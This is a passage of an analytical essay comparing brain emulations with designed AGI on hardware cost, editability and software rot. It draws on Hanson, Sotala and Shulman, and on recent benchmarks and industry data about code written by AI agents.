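Memory bandwidth limits how fast an em can run. A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second can read its 80 gigabytes of memory about 37 times a second. If the em uses each synapse once per second of its own time, it can run at most about 37 times as fast as a person, even with perfectly efficient reading. Communication delays would probably set a lower limit. At 100 times human speed, each 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in one microsecond, about the time a single message between machines takes. Hanson's guess of 1,000 times human speed would need quite different hardware.

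### One set of weights, many users

The model's advantage grows when it serves more than one user. Its weights stay the same while it works, so a chip can read a block of them from memory once and apply it to text from many users before moving on to the next block. Engineers call this batching. Each user needs private memory only for the conversation so far.

Suppose a supplier puts the model on 16 of the same chips, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 1,000, leaving 280 for conversations. If each conversation needs 2.8 gigabytes, the chips can serve 100 users at once. At 25 tokens a second per user, the memo takes 800 seconds. One user renting all 16 chips alone would pay about $7 for it, while 100 users sharing them would each pay about 7 cents.

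An em can't share its memory so easily, because its synapses change as it learns. The model takes little computing to serve partly because it doesn't learn this way. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories, in the test described earlier, reflects the same design. If employers wanted an AGI that learned each job by changing its weights, each employer would need a separate set, and much of the computing saved by batching would be lost. Suppliers could recover some of that saving by storing what each copy learned as a small addition to the shared weights.

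Copies of one em could try something similar. They start with identical synapses, so a computer could store one full set and, for each copy, a list of the synapses that have since changed. Each entry needs about six bytes to identify the synapse and one for its new strength. If 1 percent of synapses change during a working day, the list takes 7 terabytes, compared with 100 for a full copy. A hundred copies would then need 800 terabytes in total instead of 10,000. If more than about one synapse in seven changes, the list takes more space than a full copy.

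The short-lived copies Hanson expects would suit this arrangement well, because each starts from the same trained em and has only a day to diverge. But copies can share only the lasting strength of each synapse. Its temporary state, such as how depleted it is after recent spikes, differs between copies almost at once, and storing that separately for every active synapse could cancel much of the saving.

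Batching also saves time on reading memory, but copies of an em gain less from this. Every user's text passes through the model in the same regular steps. Two ems thinking about different things fire different neurons at different moments, so an event-driven simulation rarely needs to read the same synapse for both at once. The computer could go back to updating every synapse for all copies every 0.1 milliseconds. It would then read each synapse 10,000 times a second instead of once a second for each copy, so it would save reading only with more than 10,000 copies, and it would have to do the wasted arithmetic for each of them. Sharing therefore saves storage, perhaps tenfold for short-lived copies, but gives ems far less than the full benefit of batching.

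### The argument from cost

The case against ems is stronger without the generous assumptions. If one em needs Schons's 20,000 chips, at $2 an hour per chip, it costs $40,000 an hour. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the em would cost 200 times as much. Running the em at five times human speed, if the links between chips allowed it, would reduce that to 40 times as much for the same work. The same chips could run 1,250 copies of the model, at 16 chips per copy, and serve 125,000 users at once.

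On this argument, ems will probably arrive after AGI, and an AGI important to the economy must already do mental work for about a human wage or less. An em would then have to compete with a far cheaper rival. There is also no evolutionary reason for a brain to be the cheapest way to do office work on chips. Employers would therefore want ems only for jobs that require a human mind, or one particular person's mind.

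The comparison with human wages is weaker than the comparison between the em and the AGI, because it depends on the price of chips. If chips became 1,000 times cheaper, the em would cost $40 an hour and undercut the professional. But the AGI's cost would fall by the same factor, so the ratio between the two machines' costs, which is what matters when they compete with each other, would stay the same.

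Even if the em needs far more computing, the AGI wouldn't win every task, because coordination and corrections cost money too. Under the assumptions generous to the em, at ten times human speed, the memo costs $500 from the em and 7 cents from the AGI. An employer would then choose the em only if it saved about $500 in coordination and corrections, and few memos are worth that much. If chips were 1,000 times cheaper, the em would need to save only 50 cents.

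### What could narrow the gap

The usual reply is that engineers could compress ems once they understood them better. They could reduce the memory an em needs by deleting the weakest synapses, which may contribute little. They could also replace parts of the emulated brain with compact artificial networks trained to give the same outputs. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and matching the brain's performance takes only 10^15 operations per second, there is probably a lot of room to compress ems.

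Compression might not preserve the whole person. Engineers could check fairly quickly whether a compressed em answers a question as the original would, but checking whether it also changes its mind over six months as the original would means running both for six months of subjective time. An em that gives the right outputs by different internal means is also, strictly speaking, no longer an emulation, though its success could still count as a win for brain code because it was derived from a brain. Removing whole mental functions to save hardware would take the em even further from the original.

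The gap could also narrow because AI systems increasingly spend more computing on each answer, by reasoning at length before replying or by trying a problem several times and choosing the best attempt. The em's two hours take as many operations as the model uses to produce 72 million tokens. If the model made ten attempts at the memo and spent a million tokens on each, it would use 10^18 operations, and the em would need only about seven times as many.

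Those ten million tokens would cost about $36 on the shared chips. Under the generous assumptions, an em running at ten times human speed would cost $500, or $50 if compression cut its memory tenfold. So the two minds cost roughly the same when every assumption favors the em. With Schons's 20,000 chips, human speed and a model that needs only 20,000 tokens, the em costs $80,000 and the model 7 cents, a ratio of more than a million.

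The top of that range looks closer to what anyone could build today. The near tie depends on compression that nobody has tried on a human brain, and on a task that takes the AI ten million tokens but the em only two hours. Some tasks are like that, but a problem that takes an AI that many tokens will often take a person more than two hours.

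## How far an emulation can be changed to match a designed mind

Compressing an em would make it need less computing power but wouldn't make it better at the job. Many people who expect designed minds to win point to things that human minds do badly on any hardware, such as remembering reliably or answering the same question all day without getting bored. How far an em could catch up depends on how much of the brain someone would have to change.

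Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over a biological human, grouped under hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. The table sorts them instead by what an em would need to have each one, which is more useful for comparing ems with AGI. It also includes the reasons Hanson had heard for expecting human-like software to lose.

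| What an em would need | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Only a computer to run on | Copying, backup, higher speed, better hardware |
| Added tools or modest editing | Reliable memory, fast calculation, less fatigue and boredom |
| Deep redesign | New mental abilities, communication over wider scopes, exchange of skills, freedom from bias, different motives, self-modification, a basis in formal theories of learning and decision |

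AGI has no lead in the first row, except where it needs less hardware. Tools can give an em much of what the second row lists. An em with a calculator program can multiply as accurately as an AGI, and an em with searchable records doesn't have to rely on its memory of a customer. But the em has to suspect that a record matters before searching for it, whereas an AGI with the records built in might notice that the record is relevant without that suspicion. Designers can leave boredom out of an AGI, while an em's owner would have to edit the brain state or replace the bored em with a fresh copy.

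The third row is where designed minds could outperform emulations. Sotala uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light without thinking about it. A mind with a codic cortex would see just as directly that two differently written programs calculate the same sequence of numbers, while an em programmer would have to read both and work it out.

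Sotala concluded that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on how easily someone can modify the mind. He expected this to favour AGI because its builders could make it easy to understand, and it might even read its own design documents. Neither trained neural networks nor brains are obviously easy to understand.

### Editing without the source code

Programmers write source code, which has readable names and comments. Another program turns it into object code, which the machine can run but which has lost most of what would help a person understand it. In the mailing-list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine having only the object code for dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago. To build a generic financial system from them, they would have to work out which parts do the financial work and which are accidents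 of how somebody wrote each program. He thinks that extracting a generic mind from human brains would be at least that hard, so in his book he allows only a limited set of "tweaks" to ems.

Rafal Smigrodzki, who was arguing with him, thought the comparison misleading. He wrote that human brains differ only slightly from one another and that whole sciences exist to describe them. Brains also organize themselves from a few principles, he said, so most of what they contain is learned content that an engineer could leave alone. He cited brain-machine interfaces as evidence, since they use a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing to bypass the spinal cord and several brain structures and still let a patient move a limb.

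Hanson replied that nobody knows whether the principles are few, or whether they work without a lot of other detail. One example didn't persuade him that brains are more modular than ordinary software. He seems right about the electrodes. They read a signal near the brain's output, which is different from replacing a part in the middle that many other parts depend on.

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) offers better evidence for Smigrodzki's view. When surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals into the region that normally handles sound, that region learned to represent images. Sotala and Valpola infer that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs variations of one algorithm. But the paper notes that mature brains lose much of this flexibility. An adult with damage to the area for colour vision may never see colours again, while a small child with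 the same damage probably would. Employers would mostly edit adults, so they may find it easier to give an em a new source of information than to change a habit it already has.

### Choosing, copying and trying things out

An em's owner can improve it a lot without understanding the brain, starting with the choice of whom to scan. Sotala and Valpola suggest that if a worker is a tenth of a percent better than the next best and accepts being copied any number of times, their copies could fill a whole profession. Choosing people who score high on general intelligence also reduces some biases, since research Sotala cites found them less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias.

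An Econlib review of Hanson's book (2016) argues that employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so ems and other AI would differ only modestly in practice. This is plausible for temperament, but choosing which people to emulate can't supply abilities that no human has, such as those a codic cortex would provide.

After choosing and training someone, the owner can save the em at its best and run copies from that saved state. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the owner would save the em again once it had learned what the task required.

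Shulman's "severalfold" may be an overestimate. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) quotes figures from Hanson's book that people lose about 0.1 percent of their mental performance per minute of work and recover 1 percent per minute of rest. Breaks therefore take up roughly a tenth of the working day, which fresh copies would save. The rest of Shulman's gain has to come from skipping sleep, which the earlier comparison of short-lived copies already counted, and from copying the em during an unusually good hour.

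Shulman expects more from experiments. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the others. The owner could also alter the emulation to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the owner could use those without knowing why they work.

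Suppose an em costs $40 an hour and one alteration in 1,000 raises its output by 1 percent. Testing 1,000 altered copies for 40 hours each costs $1.6 million. Seventy successive gains of this size would double the em's output for $112 million, a small sum if employers run millions of copies. The estimate assumes the gains don't run out and testers can detect a difference of 1 percent. It also ignores damage that appears slowly, which Sotala would look for by testing copies over long periods.

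Developers can also improve an AGI by trial and error, and if it needs less hardware than an em, they can run more trials on the same machines. Trial and error could therefore make ems much better than people and still leave them as far behind AGI as before.

### Superorganisms

Running and deleting copies this freely is easier if the copies don't object. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would allow this. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

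Such a group could also trust its members, because it could test one saved em exhaustively, run copies of it briefly and delete them before their loyalties changed. It could also profit from its experiments without relying on patents, because its members would refrain from the free copying that drives wages down. Shulman argues that when everyone earns barely enough to pay for chips, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for them. He therefore expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

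In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of these gains. A mind can agree before it is copied that the copy will end when its money runs out, and the copy needn't love the group to keep the bargain. He also doubts that owners can adjust a mind's values without affecting the rest of it. Evolution and culture have already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

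If a group always restarts from one saved em, its copies learn different things on different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. The em that is best on average may then be worse at every task than the specialist for that task. Hanson does accept that all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one highly trained em, and that they would coordinate a little better as a result.

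Contracts are probably enough for the short tasks. They do less to prevent piracy, since a stolen em could be worth far more than a stolen program and the thief has signed nothing. Whichever view is right, superorganisms help ems compete mainly against other ems. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to intelligent programs in general, and Sotala notes that builders might make minds with no self-interest to begin with. Ems willing to sacrifice themselves could match a designed workforce in loyalty. But if AGIs can also pass skills to one another as separate modules, they would avoid the merging problem Hanson describes.

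### Cutting what the job doesn't need

Shulman worried that competition might force owners to adopt changes that raise an em's output but also raise its risk of insanity or alter its values. The stripping argument extends this worry to the removal of functions that an em's job doesn't use. These functions take up scarce hardware, so an owner who removes them can undercut one who doesn't, and after enough rounds of removal the worker is no longer a person.

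A commenter on Hanson's 2017 post described an em that searches satellite or tourist photographs for useful intelligence. It needs human judgment but might not need speech. The commenter expected most em jobs to go to software that reproduced only part of "the whole human package".

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which starts with changes that people can already make crudely with drugs. Hanson's book suggests that ems may suppress their sexuality, and Alexander expects this to happen almost immediately. He also describes simulated stimulants, which an owner could apply only to the brain regions where they help. These could leave a worker unable to let its mind wander. If employers also controlled the em's reward centre, the em would never want to do anything except its task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and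 one with no people in it.

Removing parts of an emulation to save hardware is a separate step from changing its motives, and probably a harder one. Weakening a desire may take only a small adjustment, though it saves hardly any chips. Removing speech could save many chips, but every part of the brain that relied on speech would then have to work without it.

Another commenter replied that firms find speech and higher thought very useful, so a more tightly organized economy has no obvious reason to cut them. The commenter compared ems to the cells of a large organism, which kept much of the machinery of their single-celled ancestors and put it to new uses. For example, the mechanism a bacterium uses to switch on a gene when it meets milk sugar resembles the one that makes a liver cell different from a nerve cell.

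This reply works well for jobs that involve other people, but less well for sorting photographs. Together with Hanson's doubts about separating values from the rest of a mind, it suggests that early ems would remain recognizably human. That wouldn't help them keep their jobs, because if nobody can remove the parts of an em that a task doesn't use, the employer has to keep paying for them, and an AGI that never had those parts stays cheaper.

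### From emulation research to brain-inspired AI

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that people trying to build ems might get brain-inspired AI first. Eth explains that such AI requires less hardware and less detail than an em, but a better understanding of why the brain's arrangement works. Researchers partway to an em may already know enough about how the brain learns to build a new system on the same principles. That system could take the work before the first em is ready.

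Eth thinks whether emulation or brain-inspired AI comes first depends on which tools are developed. In his view, tiny probes that record inside living synapses would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. He also accepts that finished ems might make brain-inspired AI easier to build, since the two are so similar. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon likewise called emulation "not a stable resting point".

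Hanson's comparison of the brain to object code suggests that ems have some protection against this. If nobody can extract the brain's principles, nobody can use them to build a cleaner machine, but nobody can edit ems much either. If Smigrodzki is right and the principles are few, owners can edit their ems deeply, but competitors can use the same knowledge to build something that was never an em. Ems gain most while engineers know enough to improve a brain but not enough to replace it, though that period might be short.

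Brain-inspired AI would take wages and hardware away from emulations. Brain code would survive in that AI only if its builders had copied circuits from someone's emulation, rather than just a learning rule.

### Joined minds

Ems might also catch up by connecting to one another. Sotala and Valpola describe an economist and a physicist whose fields share a connection that neither can see. They could explain their subjects to each other, but they would first have to suspect it was worth the time. If they joined minds, each could draw on knowledge he didn't know he needed. A post titled *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* argues that competition would push uploads to link up for this reason, since a brain works well partly because its parts share information so quickly.

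Connecting two biological brains directly looks far off. Between 200 and 250 million fibres connect the two halves of a brain, but an implant that Sotala and Valpola cite had 96 electrodes. Two emulations running on one computer don't face this obstacle, because a link from a neuron in one to a neuron in the other needn't differ from a link within either.

The brains would still have to learn what the new signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a biological brain to need months or even years to integrate with an "exocortex", an artificial extension that it learns to use as part of itself. Ems could go through a similar process once, at high speed, and then copy the result. Disagreement and sabotage are also barriers. Two minds that both want communism might join and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and an enemy could plant a mind designed to damage any mind that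 joined with it. Hanson describes a more limited kind of joining, in which ems read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states.

A joined pair also uses at least two ems' worth of hardware, so it has to produce more than two separate ems who talk to each other. That may happen in research, but rarely on a help line. If merging were profitable, ems would merge rather than lose the work to designed minds. Minds running brain code would still get the pay and the hardware and leave descendants, though it might be hard to say how many people were working. Sotala and Valpola expect competition to favour minds that don't mind losing their separate identity.

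The exocortex could have the opposite effect. Sotala and Valpola imagine it gradually taking over a person's mental functions as the biological brain ages. An em doesn't age, but an employer could use the same process to move work from expensive brain code to cheaper artificial code, one function at a time.

### A help-line worker, edited in steps

Suppose a company uses ems to answer a help line, and competition keeps what it pays for them equal to the cost of the hardware. These invented figures show the cost of handling 100 calls.

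| Version of the worker | Brain code | Artificial code | Total | Brain code's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient person, trained and copied when rested | $12 | $0 | $12 | 100% |
| 2. Searches customer records with a tool | $10 | $1 | $11 | 91% |
| 3. No longer minds insults | $9 | $1 | $10 | 90% |
| 4. Loses vision and control of movement | $5 | $1 | $6 | 83% |
| 5. Trained network takes over speech and product knowledge | $1 | $2 | $3 | 33% |
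| 6. Second network replaces what is left | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0% |

In version 3 the em still recognizes that a caller is angry, but it doesn't need a break after someone swears at it. By version 5 the only brain code left is a set of circuits for judging what the caller feels and wants.

At version 5, brain code no longer wins when measured by hardware, because it uses only a third of it. It also stops winning when measured by pay if several companies offer the remaining circuits. If one company owns those circuits, it can add a fee of almost $3 before the employer goes back to version 4. Brain code would then bring in nearly $4 out of $6, or about two-thirds of the pay.

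Judged by ancestry, version 5 still counts as brain code, and version 6 may too, depending on how engineers made the second network. If they trained it only on the circuits' outputs, it is a designed system for the same reason as the language model trained on someone's diary. If they copied the circuits' wiring into it, it descends from brain code even though no part of an em is running.

Whether ems are still winning is a separate question, which depends on whether the worker still counts as an em. Strictly, it stops being one at version 3, because it doesn't mind the insults and the woman it came from would have. Many people would still consider version 3 to be her, but they might change their minds at version 4, which probably can't picture her mother's face.

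If an AGI can handle the 100 calls for $5, it undercuts the first four versions, and the help line uses brain code only in version 5, which is mostly artificial. If the circuits depend on the parts that version 4 removes, the editing stops at version 3, and the AGI takes the calls from a worker who costs $10 and is still recognizably a person.

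## Integration, modularity and software decay

The dependencies that make an em hard to trim may also make it good at some jobs. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson argues that evolution and programmers produce code in very different ways, and that the results would still differ on identical chips. He thinks brain code is better integrated, meaning its many parts work well together on one task, while artificial code is more modular, meaning a change to one part forces few changes in others. He found almost no existing theory of the difference, so he outlined his own.

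### A booking program

Suppose a restaurant has a program that takes bookings by phone, on a website and at the door. At first it has a separate procedure for each, with its own way of finding a free table. A programmer who replaces all three with one shared procedure has made an abstraction. The program is shorter, and correcting a mistake in how it counts chairs takes one edit instead of three.

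Modularity depends on how the parts connect. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, gives the example of restaurant reservations. In a common design, the code that makes a reservation also finds the table and marks it as taken, so changing how the restaurant manages tables means changing the reservation code too. Jackson would have one part that only records who holds which reservation, another that only tracks free tables, and a short separate rule that connects them.

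Suppose the restaurant starts seating large groups at two tables pushed together, and a programmer adds a special case. Later the program also has to handle deposits, and then a second branch. Each special case has to work with all the earlier ones, so the tenth takes longer to add than the first and is more likely to break something, a problem known as software rot. Reorganizing the program, or refactoring, makes changes easier for a while, but eventually the owner may replace it.

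Abstraction can make a program less modular. Once all three kinds of booking use the shared procedure, a change made for phone callers can break the website. This helps explain how Hanson can describe brain code as both better abstracted and less modular.

### Why evolution and programmers write differently

Hanson's explanation starts with brain tissue, which takes up space and uses a lot of energy. Brains didn't evolve a separation between software and hardware, so a new ability couldn't be loaded into spare memory. Adding one meant growing more tissue, deleting an old ability, or representing what was already there more compactly. Hanson thinks eons of evolution made these representations more compact, which produced abstractions that many abilities share.

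Programmers have plenty of computer memory, so they can start a new task with an empty file if they first look for a program that needs only light editing and can't find one. They make few connections between new and old code, to avoid dependencies. They put only limited effort into organizing the code, because it will probably rot before the benefits of organizing it further outweigh the work. Modular code also suits the way people program, because they imagine what a short piece of code will do and edit it until the imagined result is right.

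This account of programmers is partly circular. Poorly organized programs rot faster, and programmers have less reason to organize a program well if it will soon rot. Anyone who could reorganize programs at little expense would break this cycle, so artificial code may be weak because programmers' time is expensive.

The account of evolution has gaps too. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, so evolution did add hardware when that was advantageous. A shortage of space also favors short code, which may be badly organized. Programmers of early computers sometimes saved memory by making one piece of code serve two unrelated purposes, which made their programs very hard to change. But evolution had far more time, and lineages stuck with a bad shortcut could die out.

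### What neuroscience measures

Hanson says that brains "seem" less modular than artificial code, and gives no measurement. Neuroscientists do measure modularity, but they usually mean something else by it. They treat the brain as a network, sort its parts into groups, and subtract the share of connections expected to fall within groups by chance from the share that actually do. If there are two equal groups and 90 percent of connections fall within a group, against 50 percent by chance, the score is 0.4. Brains score well above zero, so they are modular in this sense.

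Hanson could accept that result, because his claim is about what happens when a part is changed. The other 10 percent of connections might carry signals that every task needs. Evidence from brain damage bears more directly on his claim. A stroke can leave someone unable to recognize faces but still able to read, so the two abilities must be at least partly separate. But an engineer editing an em would want to replace a part with a better one, which is different from losing a part without harming the others.

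Artificial code isn't always very modular either. Jackson cites Monzo, a British bank that had more than 1,500 separate services with 9,300 dependencies, about six per service. To compare brains and programs fairly, an experimenter would alter similar parts of each and count how many other parts then needed adjusting. Nobody can do that with a living person, but an experimenter could alter a copy of an em, watch what failed and start again from the saved original. Hanson's premise is plausible but hasn't yet been tested.

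### Why programmers start again

The idea that programs decay as people change them is much older than Hanson's theory. In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system and began to formulate his laws of software evolution. Under the first law, a program used in the real world must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory. Under the second, those changes make it more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Lehman exempted programs that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as one that sorts a list. In his account, therefore, programs have to change because the world around them does, and maintenance can hold off decay.

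In 2015, Daniel Lemire, another computer scientist, disputed Hanson's view of software rot. Hanson quotes him at length in *Why Does Software Rot?*. Lemire pointed out that Linux, an operating system first written for one type of personal computer, now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android. He thought it had become thousands of times more flexible. He said some companies were replacing their Oracle databases because Oracle had not been built to run on thousands of cloud servers, not because it had got worse. He thought young programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

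Hanson replied by distinguishing content, which programmers can change without changing the rest of the system, from architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Linux could grow for decades because its architecture suited a stable problem, whereas companies that needed a different architecture had to leave Oracle. Hanson added that youthful self-indulgence can't explain how often people start new systems.

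Both could be right about Linux, which may have become easier to extend in the directions its architecture allows and harder to change in others. But Hanson's reply is difficult to test, because he seems to infer from a system's survival that its architecture fits its problem. The reply also weakens his theory, because if artificial code can last for decades when its problem is stable, long life isn't evidence of the special integration he attributes to brains.

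### Slow decay in brains

Hanson sees little sign of rot in the old, inherited systems that people use to learn. A stable environment could explain this just as well as good organization. Light, gravity and other people's faces have changed very little in a million years, so the parts of the brain that deal with them are more like Lehman's sorting program than like a booking system. Survivorship bias could also contribute, since lineages whose brains stopped adapting are no longer here to study. Lemire's examples have the same bias, since Linux is famous partly because it survived.

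The better evidence for Hanson is that people can use these old systems to learn contract law or chess, which evolution never prepared them for. A system that handles new problems without redesign must be well organized in some sense, but this supports his claim about generality more than his claim about decay.

Employers of ems would care more about what a person learns during life, and Hanson agrees that this does rot slowly, as people become less flexible with age. If experience itself causes the loss, an em with 30 years in contract law will eventually be too rigid for new kinds of contract. Its owner would have to return to a younger saved copy and pay for training again. A commenter on *Why Does Software Rot?* instead attributes older scientists' resistance to new theories to declines in working memory, energy, sleep and health, and to the careers they have invested in the old ideas.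 If so, an em could stay flexible much longer, because its simulated tissue needn't age. People gain experience as they age, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the loss of flexibility.

Hanson still held the general view in a 2025 podcast, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, where he argued that refactoring only delays the end of a large program. The episode also covers languages and legal codes, some of which seem to rot slowly or not at all. Legal codes are a difficult case for his view because people write and patch them much as they do software.

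### Which tasks each kind of code would get

Hanson expects artificial code to beat brain emulations at small, simple problems, because an emulation has to run a whole brain even for a simple calculation. He expects the same for tasks that need fast, precise communication over an area wider than one brain, and for tasks that change so quickly that somebody would soon have to write new code anyway. He expects emulations to do better at old, lasting problems that require broad judgment.

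An invented example shows how rot leads to this division. Suppose an AGI's software for a job costs $100,000 to build, and training an em for the same job costs $200,000. Adapting either one to the first small change in the job costs $5,000. Each later change costs $5,000 more than the last for the software, but still $5,000 for the em. Eventually a big change in the job makes both useless.

If three small changes come before the big one, the software costs $130,000 and the em $215,000. If ten come first, the software costs $375,000, or $350,000 if its owner rewrites it halfway through, and the em costs $250,000. The em is cheaper when there are at least seven small changes. These figures cover only building and adapting each mind. The em's savings would also have to outweigh its higher running costs, which on the earlier estimates could be thousands of times the AGI's.

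By the same reasoning, Hanson predicts that brains will hold the higher positions in organizations. Work at the bottom is usually narrow, urgent and quick to change, while work at the top allows slower responses and requires attention to more things at once. He finds the same pattern in large programs, where high-level code deals with broader and more stable matters. Some low-level tasks are exceptions because they are also highly tangled, meaning they need detailed coordination with many other tasks.

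If he is right, ems could hold few of the jobs and still earn a large share of the pay. Suppose an organization has 100 clerks, 10 supervisors and a director. AGIs do the clerical work, ems do the rest, and an em costs ten times as much per job as an AGI. Competition keeps what the employer pays for each job equal to its cost. The ems then hold about 10 percent of the jobs and earn about 52 percent of the pay.

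But this prediction conflicts with another of Hanson's. He expects artificial code to have an advantage in tasks that require considering more than one brain can hold, and directing a very large organization is such a task. An AGI that reads every department's reports might understand the whole better than an em that reads summaries. An em would do better where the director's main problem is deciding which summaries to believe, since humans have long had to do that.

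Hanson concedes that artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code, but argues that if ems come first, brain code's descendants may have improved even further by then. This is hard to reconcile with his view that brain code is difficult to understand and modify. Trial and error could improve ems, but it also works on artificial code, which engineers can redesign as well.

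### Code written by code

Hanson proposes a test that doesn't require ems. Evolution produced brain code, brains write artificial code, and he calls the code that artificial code writes "code-cubed". He reasons that a well-integrated brain gives some coherence to the code it writes, and that a less integrated writer gives less. An artificial writer is also fast and has plenty of memory, so it will tend to add new code instead of reorganizing old code. He therefore expects code-cubed to be even more modular than ordinary artificial code, less well organized, and quicker to rot.

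His example is a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a machine. When programmers change the program, they run the compiler again instead of editing its old output. One commenter on his essay added that programmers treat code generated from database designs the same way. Neither example is strong evidence of rot, because regenerating the output takes so little effort that people would do it even if the old output didn't rot.

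Programs written by language models are a better test because developers keep and extend them. The test is still imperfect, because Hanson assumes that the writer of the software is modular and poorly integrated, and a trained network may be neither.

Jackson's own trials fit the argument fairly well. A language model wrote the self-contained parts of a web application, such as posting and tagging, in one attempt, but needed several rounds to write the rules that connected them. Jackson's explanation is that the parts are familiar from many other programs, while the rules are specific to each application.

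### Repeated changes to the same program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models as coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. Each agent wrote a program and then extended it several times as new requirements arrived. The 36 problems had 196 steps in total. One problem began with a tool that searched Python files for exact text, and later steps added other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The instructions described only what the program should do, so each agent chose its own design and had to build on that design in later steps.

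The study measured two kinds of decline, erosion and verbosity. It weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten independent paths. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and verbosity rose in 75.5 percent. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the histories of 473 human Python projects. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of steps. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and contained nearly identical code for each of seven options.

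These results support Hanson's predictions of poor organization and faster decay, with some reservations. Each agent step adds a feature, while a step in a human project's history might be a one-line correction. The human code also comes from existing projects, many of them large and well maintained, rather than from people attempting the same 36 problems.

More seriously for Hanson, erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next step. The correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.21 for the program's length. If rot means that changes become harder, the study's main measure of structure captures little of it. The agents' cost per step did more than double from start to finish, but the later steps may have been harder in themselves.

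The results also don't fit his prediction of greater modularity. Logic accumulated in a few large functions. Jackson calls this conflation, meaning that one module does several jobs.

The models in the paper are now outdated. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes newer models such as GPT 6 Astra and Opus 5.5. The table compares some of the averages (lower is better).

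| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents in the paper, on average | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid sloppy code | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Opus 5.5, very high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT 6 Astra, very high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project's but still more eroded. At medium effort its erosion is 0.70, worse than the average for the older models. The best score for passing every test has risen only to 16.3 percent. The leaderboard describes more patterns of wasteful code than the paper did, so their verbosity scores may not be strictly comparable. The leaderboard also averages scores over all steps, so it can't show whether newer models' programs decay more slowly.

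The fourth row is harder for Hanson to explain. When instructed to avoid sloppy code, GPT 5.5 wrote less eroded programs than people do on average, although the share of steps at which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The instructions mostly did not slow later decline, but GPT 5.4's code improved over time with them. Some of the disorder therefore comes from what people ask for.

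### Duplication in ordinary projects

GitClear, a company that sells measurements of programmers' work, has looked for similar changes in real projects. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear's study with GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose 81 percent. Moved code, a sign that programmers are reorganizing code, fell 70 percent, and changes to code untouched for more than a year fell 74 percent. New code contained 35 percent fewer calls to other functions.

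This is the closest match to Hanson's prediction. Code with fewer calls and more copies has fewer dependencies, so it is more modular in his sense and less well organized. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, complains that AI creates a new package every time someone wants something, much as Hanson expected an artificial writer to do.

It is much less clear that AI caused the whole change. AI helped with only about a quarter of the commits (saved sets of changes). If those commits were of ordinary size and contained no moved code, and the other three quarters hadn't changed, moved code would have fallen 25 percent instead of 70. So people working without AI must also have reorganized less, or AI-assisted commits must be unusually large, or the study missed a lot of AI use.

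GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that moved code had already fallen from 25 percent of changes in 2021 to under 10 percent in 2025. The figures for duplication are also hard to reconcile, because an earlier LeadDev article reported an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks during 2024, far more than the later study found over a longer period. GitClear probably changed its measure or its sample.

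### One company's developers

The strongest evidence against rapid decay comes from a company where AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes by April 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that are added to the main program) per engineer. Average output per active developer roughly doubled within ten months.

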